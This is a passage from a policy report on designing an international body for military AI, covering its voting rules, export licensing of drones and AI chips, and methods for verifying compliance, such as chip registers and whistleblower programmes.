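| Stands unless three-quarters of all seats reject it | 31 against to stop it | Stands | Stopped |
| Reverse consensus | 41 against to stop it | Stands | Stands |

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, which has allowed Russia to obstruct updates to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine. Other members have had to introduce new controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for doing so and some members would oppose it. A body for military AI would need to update its lists more often than Wassenaar does, so such obstruction would cripple it sooner.

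The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes by reverse consensus, meaning that a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Independent panels write the rulings, which limits the danger of a baseless one. The rule moves power from member governments to the experts who draft the decision, so the great powers would probably refuse it for findings about their own weapons. One good voting rule is also not enough, because other decisions can still be blocked. The organization's members appoint appeal judges by ordinary consensus, and by December 2019 American objections to new appointments had left the appeals body with too few judges to hear cases.

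The OPCW has the nearest equivalent in arms control. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, whereas most of the Council's other decisions need a two-thirds majority in favour. Those who want to prevent an inspection must therefore find the votes, though a large majority can still stop a frivolous one. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how the rule works in practice.

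The AI body could copy this mixture. An inspection does limited harm if the suspicion proves wrong, so it could go ahead unless three-quarters of the board object. A finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions, so it should need votes in favour, such as two-thirds of those cast, with the accuser and the accused excluded. Members could use the same two-thirds rule to update the lists, appoint the director and approve the budget, so that no single state could stop the body by blocking its hiring or spending.

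### Staff and budget

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of three full-time staff, who mostly handle the annual reports. The IAEA had about 2,500 staff and a budget of $700 million when Chesterman wrote in 2021. He compares the agency to the local government of a small town and notes that it was less than a quarter the size of Tokyo's fire department.

At the IAEA's ratio of about $280,000 per employee, a body with 300 staff would cost about $84 million a year. This is only a rough guide, because the IAEA also promotes nuclear medicine, agriculture and power, so its budget pays for much more than inspections. AI specialists may also cost more than nuclear inspectors, since the body would compete for them with the companies it has to examine.

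Their work would include interpreting tests of models, predicting new capabilities and finding new ways to detect violations. Wasil and colleagues suspect that an organisation that only polices others will struggle to attract them, and suggest giving it more inspiring work as well. The choice of national representatives matters too. In the IAEA's early years, many governments sent the heads of their nuclear agencies, but they gradually switched to diplomats. A board of diplomats could negotiate a sanctions referral, but it would depend heavily on the staff to explain whether a software update had turned an ordinary drone fleet into a forbidden swarm.

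### Proposals for an AI agency

Several scholars and governments have proposed an international organisation for AI. Most of these proposals mainly address safety or civilian regulation, and few discuss weapons in detail.

Chesterman's proposal comes closest to the body described here. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would follow the IAEA model, with a governing board of states and an expert staff. Its main "red line" would be weaponised AI, by which he means lethal autonomous weapons without "meaningful human control" and, more broadly, systems that humans might be unable to control or contain. The agency would also set safety standards, collect information about dangerous systems with no identifiable owner, and coordinate the response to emergencies. Enforcement would stay with states and, in serious cases, the Security Council.

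Chesterman sees no reason why a ban on lethal autonomous weapons could not be achieved if it applies to all sides, since states have given up chemical, biological and blinding weapons. But the proposal has gaps as a basis for sanctions. States disagree about what counts as "meaningful human control", and the red line does not clearly cover a model that helps a ministry's scientists make a pathogen while staying fully under control.

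Five years later, Chesterman (2026) was more doubtful about the politics. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, he writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new structure at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024. He argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, as the League of Nations followed the First World War and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he cites as a case of swift action, shows that the crisis need not be a war. Still, a designer may have to prepare a text now and wait for a serious incident before governments take it up.

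Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose setting up an International Artificial Intelligence Organization right away, as an informal forum in a neutral country that would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. Members could give it binding powers later, once they understood the technology and agreed on more. By their criteria, weapons call for binding commitments, because violations are likely and hard to detect. They expect strong oversight and enforcement to become indispensable in the long run. But they also expect states to resist handing over authority on weaponised AI because it directly affects national security, so at first the organisation could do little about weapons except offer advice.

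Starting with non-binding arrangements allows work to begin at once, but it assumes that they will later become binding. So far that has not happened in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. More time to talk does not help much when the states with the most advanced weapons prefer no rule.

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science, a governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a research project would work on safety. Only the governance organisation resembles a body to regulate AI weapons. Its monitoring could range from self-reporting, through FATF-style reviews of national regulation, to inspections of large data centres. States might also refuse AI imports from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as they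 bar flights from countries without approval from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

Ho and colleagues treat arms control as a more distant prospect. Governments would fear that rivals were cheating in secret, and that inspectors would carry military secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues consider adequate monitoring between hostile great powers very difficult, though they think agreements to manage smaller rivalries may be feasible. The collaborative could help by offering its technology to countries that agree to restrict military AI.

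### The calls of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They also call for mandatory testing by companies before release, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

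Some news outlets, including the Romanian site DCNews, reported 22 signatory states (*22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The Finnish president's official announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. They include both the president and the prime minister of Finland, and the president of the European Commission.

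The text does not mention weapons, findings of non-compliance or penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. "Enable verification" could mean an inspectorate or a laboratory that helps governments run their own tests. The sponsors had not settled on a form. DCNews, relaying a Politico interview, reports that Stubb preferred something like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open, while Støre saw promise in the smaller G7 and G20 groups of leading economies. No leader of a permanent Security Council member had signed at the launch.

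American and Chinese experts published narrower proposals the same month. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

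Neither government had endorsed these ideas, but the two could adopt them without creating an agency. The ideas address the danger of AI in nuclear command more directly than any of the larger proposals do. But they would not stop a third country from building a swarm or a biological weapon, and a bilateral arrangement depends on the relationship between its members. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

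### Whether software spreads too easily for an IAEA model

IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, but software is easy to copy. Ho and colleagues warn that outsiders may imitate a widely available model or steal its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. They also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Many states could soon reach a threshold that only rich states could reach when members signed the treaty.

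A common reply is that advanced AI still depends on physical equipment. Training the most capable models takes large amounts of computing power, and a few countries dominate the supply of chips and cloud computing. Chesterman points to American export controls on advanced chips as proof that some states can still restrict who develops such systems. The reply applies better to the newest models than to older ones, because falling costs let developers match last year's performance with fewer chips. It also doesn't apply to stolen models, which thieves can use without retraining them.

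Controls on the models themselves have proved fragile. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips.

Another reply is that basic nuclear knowledge spread, as the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it inevitably would, yet only a handful of states have nuclear weapons. Chesterman attributes this to governments' decisions not to build them and to a system that verifies those decisions. But a state that knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, whereas for a general-purpose model the knowledge and the useful product are almost the same thing.

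The body would not have to control all software. A swarm of 10,000 armed drones needs factories, batteries, explosives and storage, while a biological weapon needs a laboratory and trained staff. Inspectors could concentrate on these and treat the software as evidence of what the equipment is for. Rules about general-purpose models would still be hard to enforce, because a ministry could run the models on ordinary commercial servers. Rules about large swarms would be much easier to enforce, although inspectors who find 10,000 drones in a warehouse would still need access to the code to learn whether the drones choose their own targets.

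## Licensing the sale of military AI

A government that cannot build 10,000 armed drones may be able to buy them, or buy the parts and software and assemble them. The body would therefore need to regulate sales as well as development. States already license exports of arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the body could adapt that system.

### How a licensed sale works

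Suppose a company in a member state wants to sell a foreign army loitering munitions that pick their own targets. The munitions are on the members' shared control list, so the company applies to its own government for a licence. Officials then check who the end user is, what the weapons are for, and whether the buyer might pass them on. They usually ask for a certificate in which the buyer promises not to resell the weapons without permission.

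If the officials refuse a license, they notify the other members so that the buyer cannot turn to a supplier who is unaware of the refusal. If they approve it, they can attach conditions, such as visits after delivery to count the weapons and compare serial numbers.

The weak point of licensing is that each government decides for itself which sales to approve, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Arrangement's founding text, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), does not oblige members to refuse a sale that another member has refused. In COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, members could veto one another's sales. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, Wassenaar members start from a presumption of refusal for the most sensitive dual-use items, but a government can still approve the sale.

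The body could require any member to consult the others before making a sale that one of them has refused, and let the board settle disagreements. Members would also need to tell each other which sales they approve, or a buyer could hide the purchase of a swarm by splitting the order among many suppliers.

### What the existing arrangements cover

Four arrangements already deal with parts of this trade.

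| Arrangement | Who is bound | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, by political commitment only | Military equipment, including drones, and many sensors, computers and electronics | Each member's licensing office and customs |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 states, by political commitment only | Missiles and drones, by range and payload, and their parts | Each member's licensing office and customs |
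| Arms Trade Treaty | More than 110 parties, by law | Eight classes of conventional arms, with their ammunition and parts | Each party; there are no inspectors |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members, by law | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery and related materials | Each state; a Security Council committee reviews progress |

Wassenaar's munitions list covers drones built for military use, whether a human or software picks the target. The 400 munitions in the example would therefore need a licence, but their autonomy would not subject them to stricter rules. The members updated their lists in December 2025 despite Russia's obstruction, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official statement (2025). China, Israel and Iran, which all export military drones, are not members.

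The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, a drone falls into its strictest class, Category I, if it can fly at least 300 km and carry at least 500 kg. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports in that class. These limits suit a missile with a nuclear warhead better than a swarm of drones. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone can fly more than 1,000 km, but its warhead weighs only about 50 kg, so it falls outside Category I. The limits apply to each drone separately, even though a thousand Shaheds could carry 50 tonnes of explosives.

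The United States has loosened the regime's limits for its own exports. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating some Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, which removed the presumption of denial. The Biden administration kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Since September 2025 the State Department has reviewed drone exports case by case, as it does sales of manned fighter aircraft. This made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, according to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). In August 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed further controls on drones and their software, partly because buyers could now get similar items elsewhere, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export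 Controls for UAVs* (2026).

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further, presenting targeted sales of more capable American drones and missiles as part of the solution to today's security problems. The State Department says its reviews will still guard against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. The United States could adopt the new policy alone because the regime has no authority to overrule a member's reading of the rules.

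The Arms Trade Treaty, which is legally binding and has been in force since 2014, covers eight classes of weapons, including battle tanks, combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. An armed drone can count as a combat aircraft, but targeting software sold separately fits none of the classes. Article 6 forbids member states to approve a sale that would break a Security Council arms embargo, or one they know would supply weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Article 7 also requires them to refuse a sale that carries an overriding risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. China joined in 2020. Russia never signed, and the United States and Turkey signed but did not ratify.

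Resolution 1540 binds even states that belong to no suppliers' club. It requires every UN member to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups and to control exports of related materials. But an unmanned system counts as a means of delivery only if it was specially designed to deliver such weapons, so a terrorist group's drone swarm with ordinary explosives would not qualify. An AI model that helps to design a pathogen might qualify as related technology if a treaty, a suppliers' arrangement or a national control list covered it. The Security Council's committee helps governments write the necessary laws but cannot punish those that fail to do so.

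### Finished weapons: the Kargu-2 in Libya

Finished weapons are the easiest goods to license because few manufacturers make them, their military uses are obvious, and investigators can often identify the model from wreckage. But a licensing requirement does not restrain a government that wants the sale to go ahead.

The best-known example is Turkey's Kargu-2 drones in Libya, where the Security Council has banned arms transfers since 2011. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), independent investigators who report to the Council's sanctions committee, listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the ban. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that can recognise targets with onboard software and explodes close to them. Its maker, STM, belongs to the Turkish state.

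The Panel identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. It was one of about 20 entries against Turkey on a list of equipment and training for the government in Tripoli. The list also included 6 air-defence missile systems, 12 anti-aircraft guns and 4 frigates. Investigators also found letters in which Libya's interior ministry asked to send about €70 million, and later about €170 million, to a Turkish arms group. The investigators were almost certain the money was for military equipment.

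Turkey also used its navy to protect the trade. On 10 June 2020 a European naval operation tried three times to inspect the freighter *Cirkin*, but Turkish frigates stopped it, and the ship unloaded in Libya the next day. Other governments armed the opposing side, under the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel counted at least 505 Russian military cargo flights to Libya in 2020. The Panel named no state responsible for two other loitering munitions, the Israeli-made Harpy and the Polish-made Warmate, because identifying a weapon's maker does not always identify its supplier.

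The trade continued after the findings. *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) reports that the Panel found continuous breaches of the embargo between October 2024 and February 2026. Turkey was again among the states in breach, along with Belarus, Egypt, Italy and Pakistan.

It is much less certain that any Kargu-2 attacked on its own. The Panel wrote that autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating fighters and did not need a data link to an operator. The law professor Hitoshi Nasu points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the Panel never said for certain that a Kargu-2 had attacked on its own. Some newspapers nevertheless concluded that a robot had killed people without human control for the first time. The drone also has a manual mode, and STM's chief executive insisted that an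 operator presses a button to attack, according to The EurAsian Times.

Experts read the Panel's wording differently. In a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Kallenborn said the wording "heavily implies" that machine-learning software chose targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the drone could work that way, but "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. Kallenborn himself added that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not it is working that way.

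Doubt about whether the weapons had been used autonomously did not weaken the embargo finding, because the embargo covers all arms. A rule against selling weapons that have been used autonomously would have required evidence of such use, which the Panel did not have. The body's control list should therefore cover drones that can choose their own targets, whichever mode the buyer says it will use.

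### Components: foreign electronics in Russian and Iranian drones

Controls on components are weaker because the same part may go into a drone, a tractor or a washing machine. A part also changes hands several times before it reaches a weapons factory. The manufacturer may sell lawfully to a distributor, whose customer then resells to a front company.

Investigators have found many such parts in the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia fires at Ukraine and now makes itself as the Geran-2. In 2022, Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, found parts from more than 70 companies in 13 countries, according to StateWatch's *Iranian Shaheds* (2025). The American share of the parts fell from 82% that year to 57% in 2024. In an earlier sample of 174 foreign parts from three drone models used by Russia, 69% came from American companies, according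 to B4Ukraine's *2/3 of foreign components in Russian drones are made in the US*.

These percentages do not show that American companies broke the rules. They count parts regardless of value or importance, and a part's brand does not show who shipped it. B4Ukraine's headline names China as the main supplier. The Iran Primer says Iranian engineers choose American parts because they are cheap, widely available, well documented and compatible with other electronics.

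By early August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). Ukrinform's *Russia replacing American components in Shahed drones with Chinese ones* reports an earlier count of 4,672 parts in 164 systems. The increase is partly due to analysts examining more wreckage, so it does not measure the flow of parts.

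Some of these parts run AI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001*, published in June 2025, lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer sold to developers and hobbyists, among the drone's parts. The agency later reported a related module, the Jetson Orin NX, in a Russian cruise missile. Analysts think this module helps the missile detect targets and adjust its course in the final approach. Markings showed that the manufacturer packaged it as recently as October 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*.

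Nvidia closed its Russian offices in 2022. It told reporters that many resellers sell used Jetson modules and that it "cannot track products after they are sold", according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. End-user checks and visits after delivery depend on someone knowing where the goods are, and nobody has that information for a mass-market module.

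Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, nevertheless argues that pressure works. Dutch parts have almost disappeared from newer Russian drones, which he calls "direct proof" in Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026). This shows that manufacturers and governments can cut off one source, but Russia may still find another. Ukrinform reported that most of the parts in one Shahed that Ukrainian analysts examined were Chinese, including the main chip that helps the drone resist jamming. Russia reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones in August 2026.

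### AI chips and smuggling

American controls on AI chips mainly cover the powerful data-centre processors that developers use to train and run large models. The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Its 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The Jetson Orin NX, which Nvidia advertised at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, scores about 800. Recognising a target takes much less computing power than training a large model, so a missile's chip can fall far below the threshold.

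In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, which reversed years of export policy, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export chips of roughly that power to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. It continued to presume refusal for more powerful chips.

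In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. All three had links to the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). An intermediary company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of equipment, and the men allegedly used thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors, as reported in BBC's *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips*. If so, inspectors who only counted the machines after delivery would have found nothing wrong.

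Prosecutors brought a second case that month over an attempt to buy 750 servers, 600 of them containing restricted chips, for about $170 million through companies in Thailand. The deal appeared to collapse by February 2024, and Nvidia and Supermicro had alerted the authorities, according to The Daily Signal. At that average price of about $227,000 a server, the $2.5 billion in the other case would buy about 11,000 servers, though some of them may not have gone to China.

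Both cases rest on allegations that have not been proven in court. Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers' failure shows that its checks work. The think tank FDD argues from the larger case that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Nvidia's argument is fair for the Thai order, but a failed attempt cannot show how many other buyers got through, because criminal cases reveal only the smuggling that someone noticed.

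### Software and model weights

Software is the hardest to license. A developer can send a model's weights abroad without going through customs, and the buyer can copy them without the seller knowing. An end-user certificate therefore depends almost entirely on the buyer's honesty, and inspectors who visit after delivery cannot establish how many copies exist. If the developer has published the weights, there is no sale to license. Wassenaar's dual-use list exempts software in the public domain. The United States tried to control the weights of certain closed models in 2025, but the attempt did not last.

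Licensing access to a model would work better than licensing copies of it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check its customers, watch for suspicious use and cut off a weapons ministry. Members could require those checks before a company sells its most capable models. The checks would not stop someone who steals the weights, or a government whose own companies supply the model.

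Regulators can more easily control software inside a finished weapon, because the manufacturer usually continues to supply updates. A licence for a surveillance drone could require a new application before the manufacturer adds software that selects targets. Without that condition, an army could buy an ordinary drone under a lenient licence and later receive an update that makes it an autonomous weapon.

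### Objections to export controls

Critics argue that refusing a sale encourages the buyer to make the product at home or find another supplier. The Chinese chips in newer Shaheds support this, and the American rule of August 2026 reflects the same argument for some drones. Defenders reply that replacements take time and money and may perform worse. That reply is stronger for advanced AI chips, which few companies can make, than for the cheap electronics in an attack drone. The body could drop widely available parts from its list and concentrate on scarce ones, but it would then control very little of what goes into a swarm of cheap drones.

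Poorer states complain that buyers must accept the control lists that suppliers write. South Africa is the only African member of Wassenaar. Drones and AI chips also have uses in farming and medicine, but cautious licensing officials may refuse a hospital or a university because refusing is safer for them. In Wassenaar's founding text, members promise not to impede "bona fide civil transactions", as the WTO notes, but the supplier decides which transactions qualify.

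One reply is that uncontrolled sales can harm poorer states too, as they did in Libya, where foreign governments armed both sides. That justifies controlling weapons sales but not excluding buyers from the decisions. A body with broad membership could give importing states votes on the control list, set deadlines for licences and require written reasons for refusals. It could also let a refused buyer appeal to the board. Suppliers would lose some freedom to refuse sales for commercial or political reasons, so they would probably accept appeals on civilian goods long before appeals on weapons.

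## Detecting forbidden development

Licence records cover only the sales that governments report, so the body needs another way to detect a state that builds a forbidden weapon itself or smuggles in the parts. Its evidence must also be good enough to persuade governments to impose sanctions when doing so would lose them trade.

### What inspectors could and could not observe

Building weapons in large numbers leaves traces, such as orders for parts and flights over test ranges. Suppose a factory declares that it made 6,000 drones with four motors each, which would take 24,000 motors. If its suppliers' invoices show 40,000, the factory either has a large stock of spare motors or made up to 4,000 undeclared drones.

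Large data centres leave traces too, mainly through their electricity use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a determined government could power a secret site without the public grid. Each year's new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the last. At that rate, a data centre built four years later could match those 100,000 chips on about 20 megawatts. Chip purchases may be easier to track, because fewer than 20 plants worldwide made the most advanced chips in 2024.

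A weapon's degree of autonomy is much harder to observe. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one. An inspector may see the camera on a drone but not the algorithm that interprets the pictures. Even an inspector who reads the code learns only what the drone could do that day. If the permitted and forbidden versions differ only in software, the army can install the forbidden one after the inspectors leave and update a whole fleet far faster than it could build new missiles.

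Inspectors could leave behind devices that report any change in the software, or manufacturers could fix the permitted code in hardware that nobody can rewrite. CNAS says both ideas need more technical work, and calls inspection a weak solution until someone solves the problem of software updates after an inspection. Limits on powerful AI chips would not cover the small ones that guide missiles.

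Members could instead regulate behaviour that other countries can observe, such as how an unmanned warship acts near their ships. They could then check compliance without inspecting the weapon's programming. But such a rule could not cover AI in nuclear command, which outsiders cannot observe, and a software update could change a ship's behaviour overnight.

The most practical alternative for drone swarms is to base limits on hardware that inspectors can see. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

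Such a limit would also cover ordinary drones with human pilots, which neither Russia nor Ukraine would give up because both use them every day. A narrower limit might cover equipment that can launch hundreds of drones at once. Inspectors could count these launchers, and armies that fly drones one at a time would lose little. However, a government could still improvise launchers from trucks.

### Research on verifying large-scale AI

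Much of the technical research on verifying AI agreements concerns very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers computing work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart also focus on general-purpose AI and leave autonomous weapons to other researchers.

The methods in both studies would mostly fail to detect small models that run on weapons. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The methods are more relevant to general-purpose models that could help a ministry's scientists make a pathogen. They could show that a state had trained such a model or was running it on a large scale, but would probably not detect a single laboratory asking it questions.

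Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four checks:

1. The state used its declared chips for the work it reported.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat has to defeat only the weakest of the four checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four. If one layer fails, another may still expose the violation. One layer consists of security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, with taps that record the data passing between chips in one and sensors that measure such things as power use in the other. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

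### Declarations, satellites and site visits

Verification starts with declarations. For large-scale AI, companies and governments would report which chips they own and what they have used them for. For drones, members could declare factories, depots, test ranges and the number of drones produced. Declarations are easy to falsify, but inspectors can compare them with invoices and stocks. Requiring declarations also makes any undeclared factory a violation, even if nobody can establish which software its drones were going to run.

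Satellite images can show the construction of data centres and power lines, and infrared images can show a building that gives off heat steadily all day. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the images would distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one. A government could also build underground or divide the work among many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore consider satellite images only a supplement, though they add that hiding a site creates new risks for the state. For example, few companies know how to build a data centre under water, and their employees might reveal the project.

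Intelligence agencies can add evidence from informants, intercepted messages and financial records without the suspected state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. But an agency that wants to protect an informant may refuse to show its evidence to other governments. Baker and colleagues suggest that, in an agreement between the United States and China, a third country could rely on each of the two to watch the other. That would work less well when both rivals have a reason to accuse or protect the same small state.

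On-site inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, check their serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone removes any chips. They could also compare the electricity the site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet.

Baker and colleagues rate inspections lower when the aim is to find hidden data centres, because inspectors first have to know where to go. Both judgements can be right, since counting chips at a known site is much easier than finding a hidden one.

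### Chip registers and mechanisms built into chips

Under a chip register, every owner of advanced AI chips reports how many it has and where they are, and each sale updates the record. Inspectors then visit a random sample of sites. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory, so these would be easier to keep track of than the millions already in use. The register would not cover the cheap modules in attack drones unless members were willing to register a mass-market product.

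In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine an international body that keeps registers of chip plants, chips and data centres, while national intelligence agencies look for evasion. They still expect small amounts of unregistered computing power to go undetected.

Servers in several countries could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds cannot be in Europe. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if a state extracts the key and puts it in another machine. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to withstand the most capable governments.

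A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to the AI chip. That processor checks what the chip is doing and can block forbidden work, and a sealed case disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

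Every government would have to trust that the factory had not deliberately weakened the secure processors. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in 1,000. If a state slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The chance is more than 99% for 5,000 compromised devices, but only about 10% for 100. Sampling would deter large-scale cheating much more than it would deter the theft of a single model, which might require only one compromised device.

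### Records of computing work

A register of chips does not show how they were used, so a data centre would also keep records of its work, and inspectors would check whether those records account for all the available chip time. A centre that runs 10,000 chips for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours to explain. If its records cover 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 would be enough to run about 970 chips on unrecorded work for the whole month.

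The records may be false, so inspectors would re-run small, randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results with the records. They would need the model and its training data, which the owner will not hand over, so both sides would have to trust a separate data centre to run the test and release only the result. Power meters or network taps could show whether the chips had done more work than was recorded. Baker and colleagues warn that these measurements are imprecise, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of a state designing its data to defeat the test.

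A cruder method would not require inspectors to see any code. They could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the flow of data between the groups. The chips could still run models that answer text questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising options if governments need verification soon, though it would also slow some permitted work with images and video.

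### Whistleblowers and interviews

The people who build a system often know whether it breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. A government that wants to hide a project of that size has to keep many people quiet.

Under the proposal, employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they would know if one was false. They would meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for the state to stop them from speaking. The programme could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Inspectors would ask questions only within an agreed scope, so that staff could report a violation without revealing unrelated secrets. Inspectors would also interview employees who had not come forward and look for inconsistencies in their accounts.

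Reports from insiders are also the best way to detect forbidden small models on weapons, because the engineers who write targeting software know whether it waits for human approval. But a weapons ministry can use a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs. In a dictatorship, a secure telephone line gives little protection to an engineer whose family the police can arrest. Members could offer asylum to witnesses and their relatives, but the relatives would first have to leave the country.

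### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each method would take to design and put into use. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but they distinguish methods that states could use with little preparation from those that need research. The last column of the table applies the methods to a case that neither study covers in detail.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | Baker and colleagues' assessment | Use against a small model on a weapon |
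|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Less than 1 year | Useful, but existing chips are a challenge | Very little |
| Satellite images | Less than 1 year | Only a supplement | May show factories and test ranges |
| Counting equipment at known sites | Less than 1 year for chips | Helps to track chips | Can count drones but not show their autonomy |
| Informants, whistleblowers and interviews | Less than 1 year | Need little preparation; reliability unclear | The best source on what the software does |
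| Location reports from chips | 2–4 years | Security features in chips need more research | None |
| FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Needs more research | None, unless weapons use such chips |
| Re-running recorded work | 1–5 years, and 1–6 for a trusted data centre | Needs more research | None |

These estimates are optimistic. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would act with the determination the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the figures. The estimates also count years only from when governments begin serious work. Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not been peer reviewed, recorded $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related mechanisms in 2025. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars evading verification.

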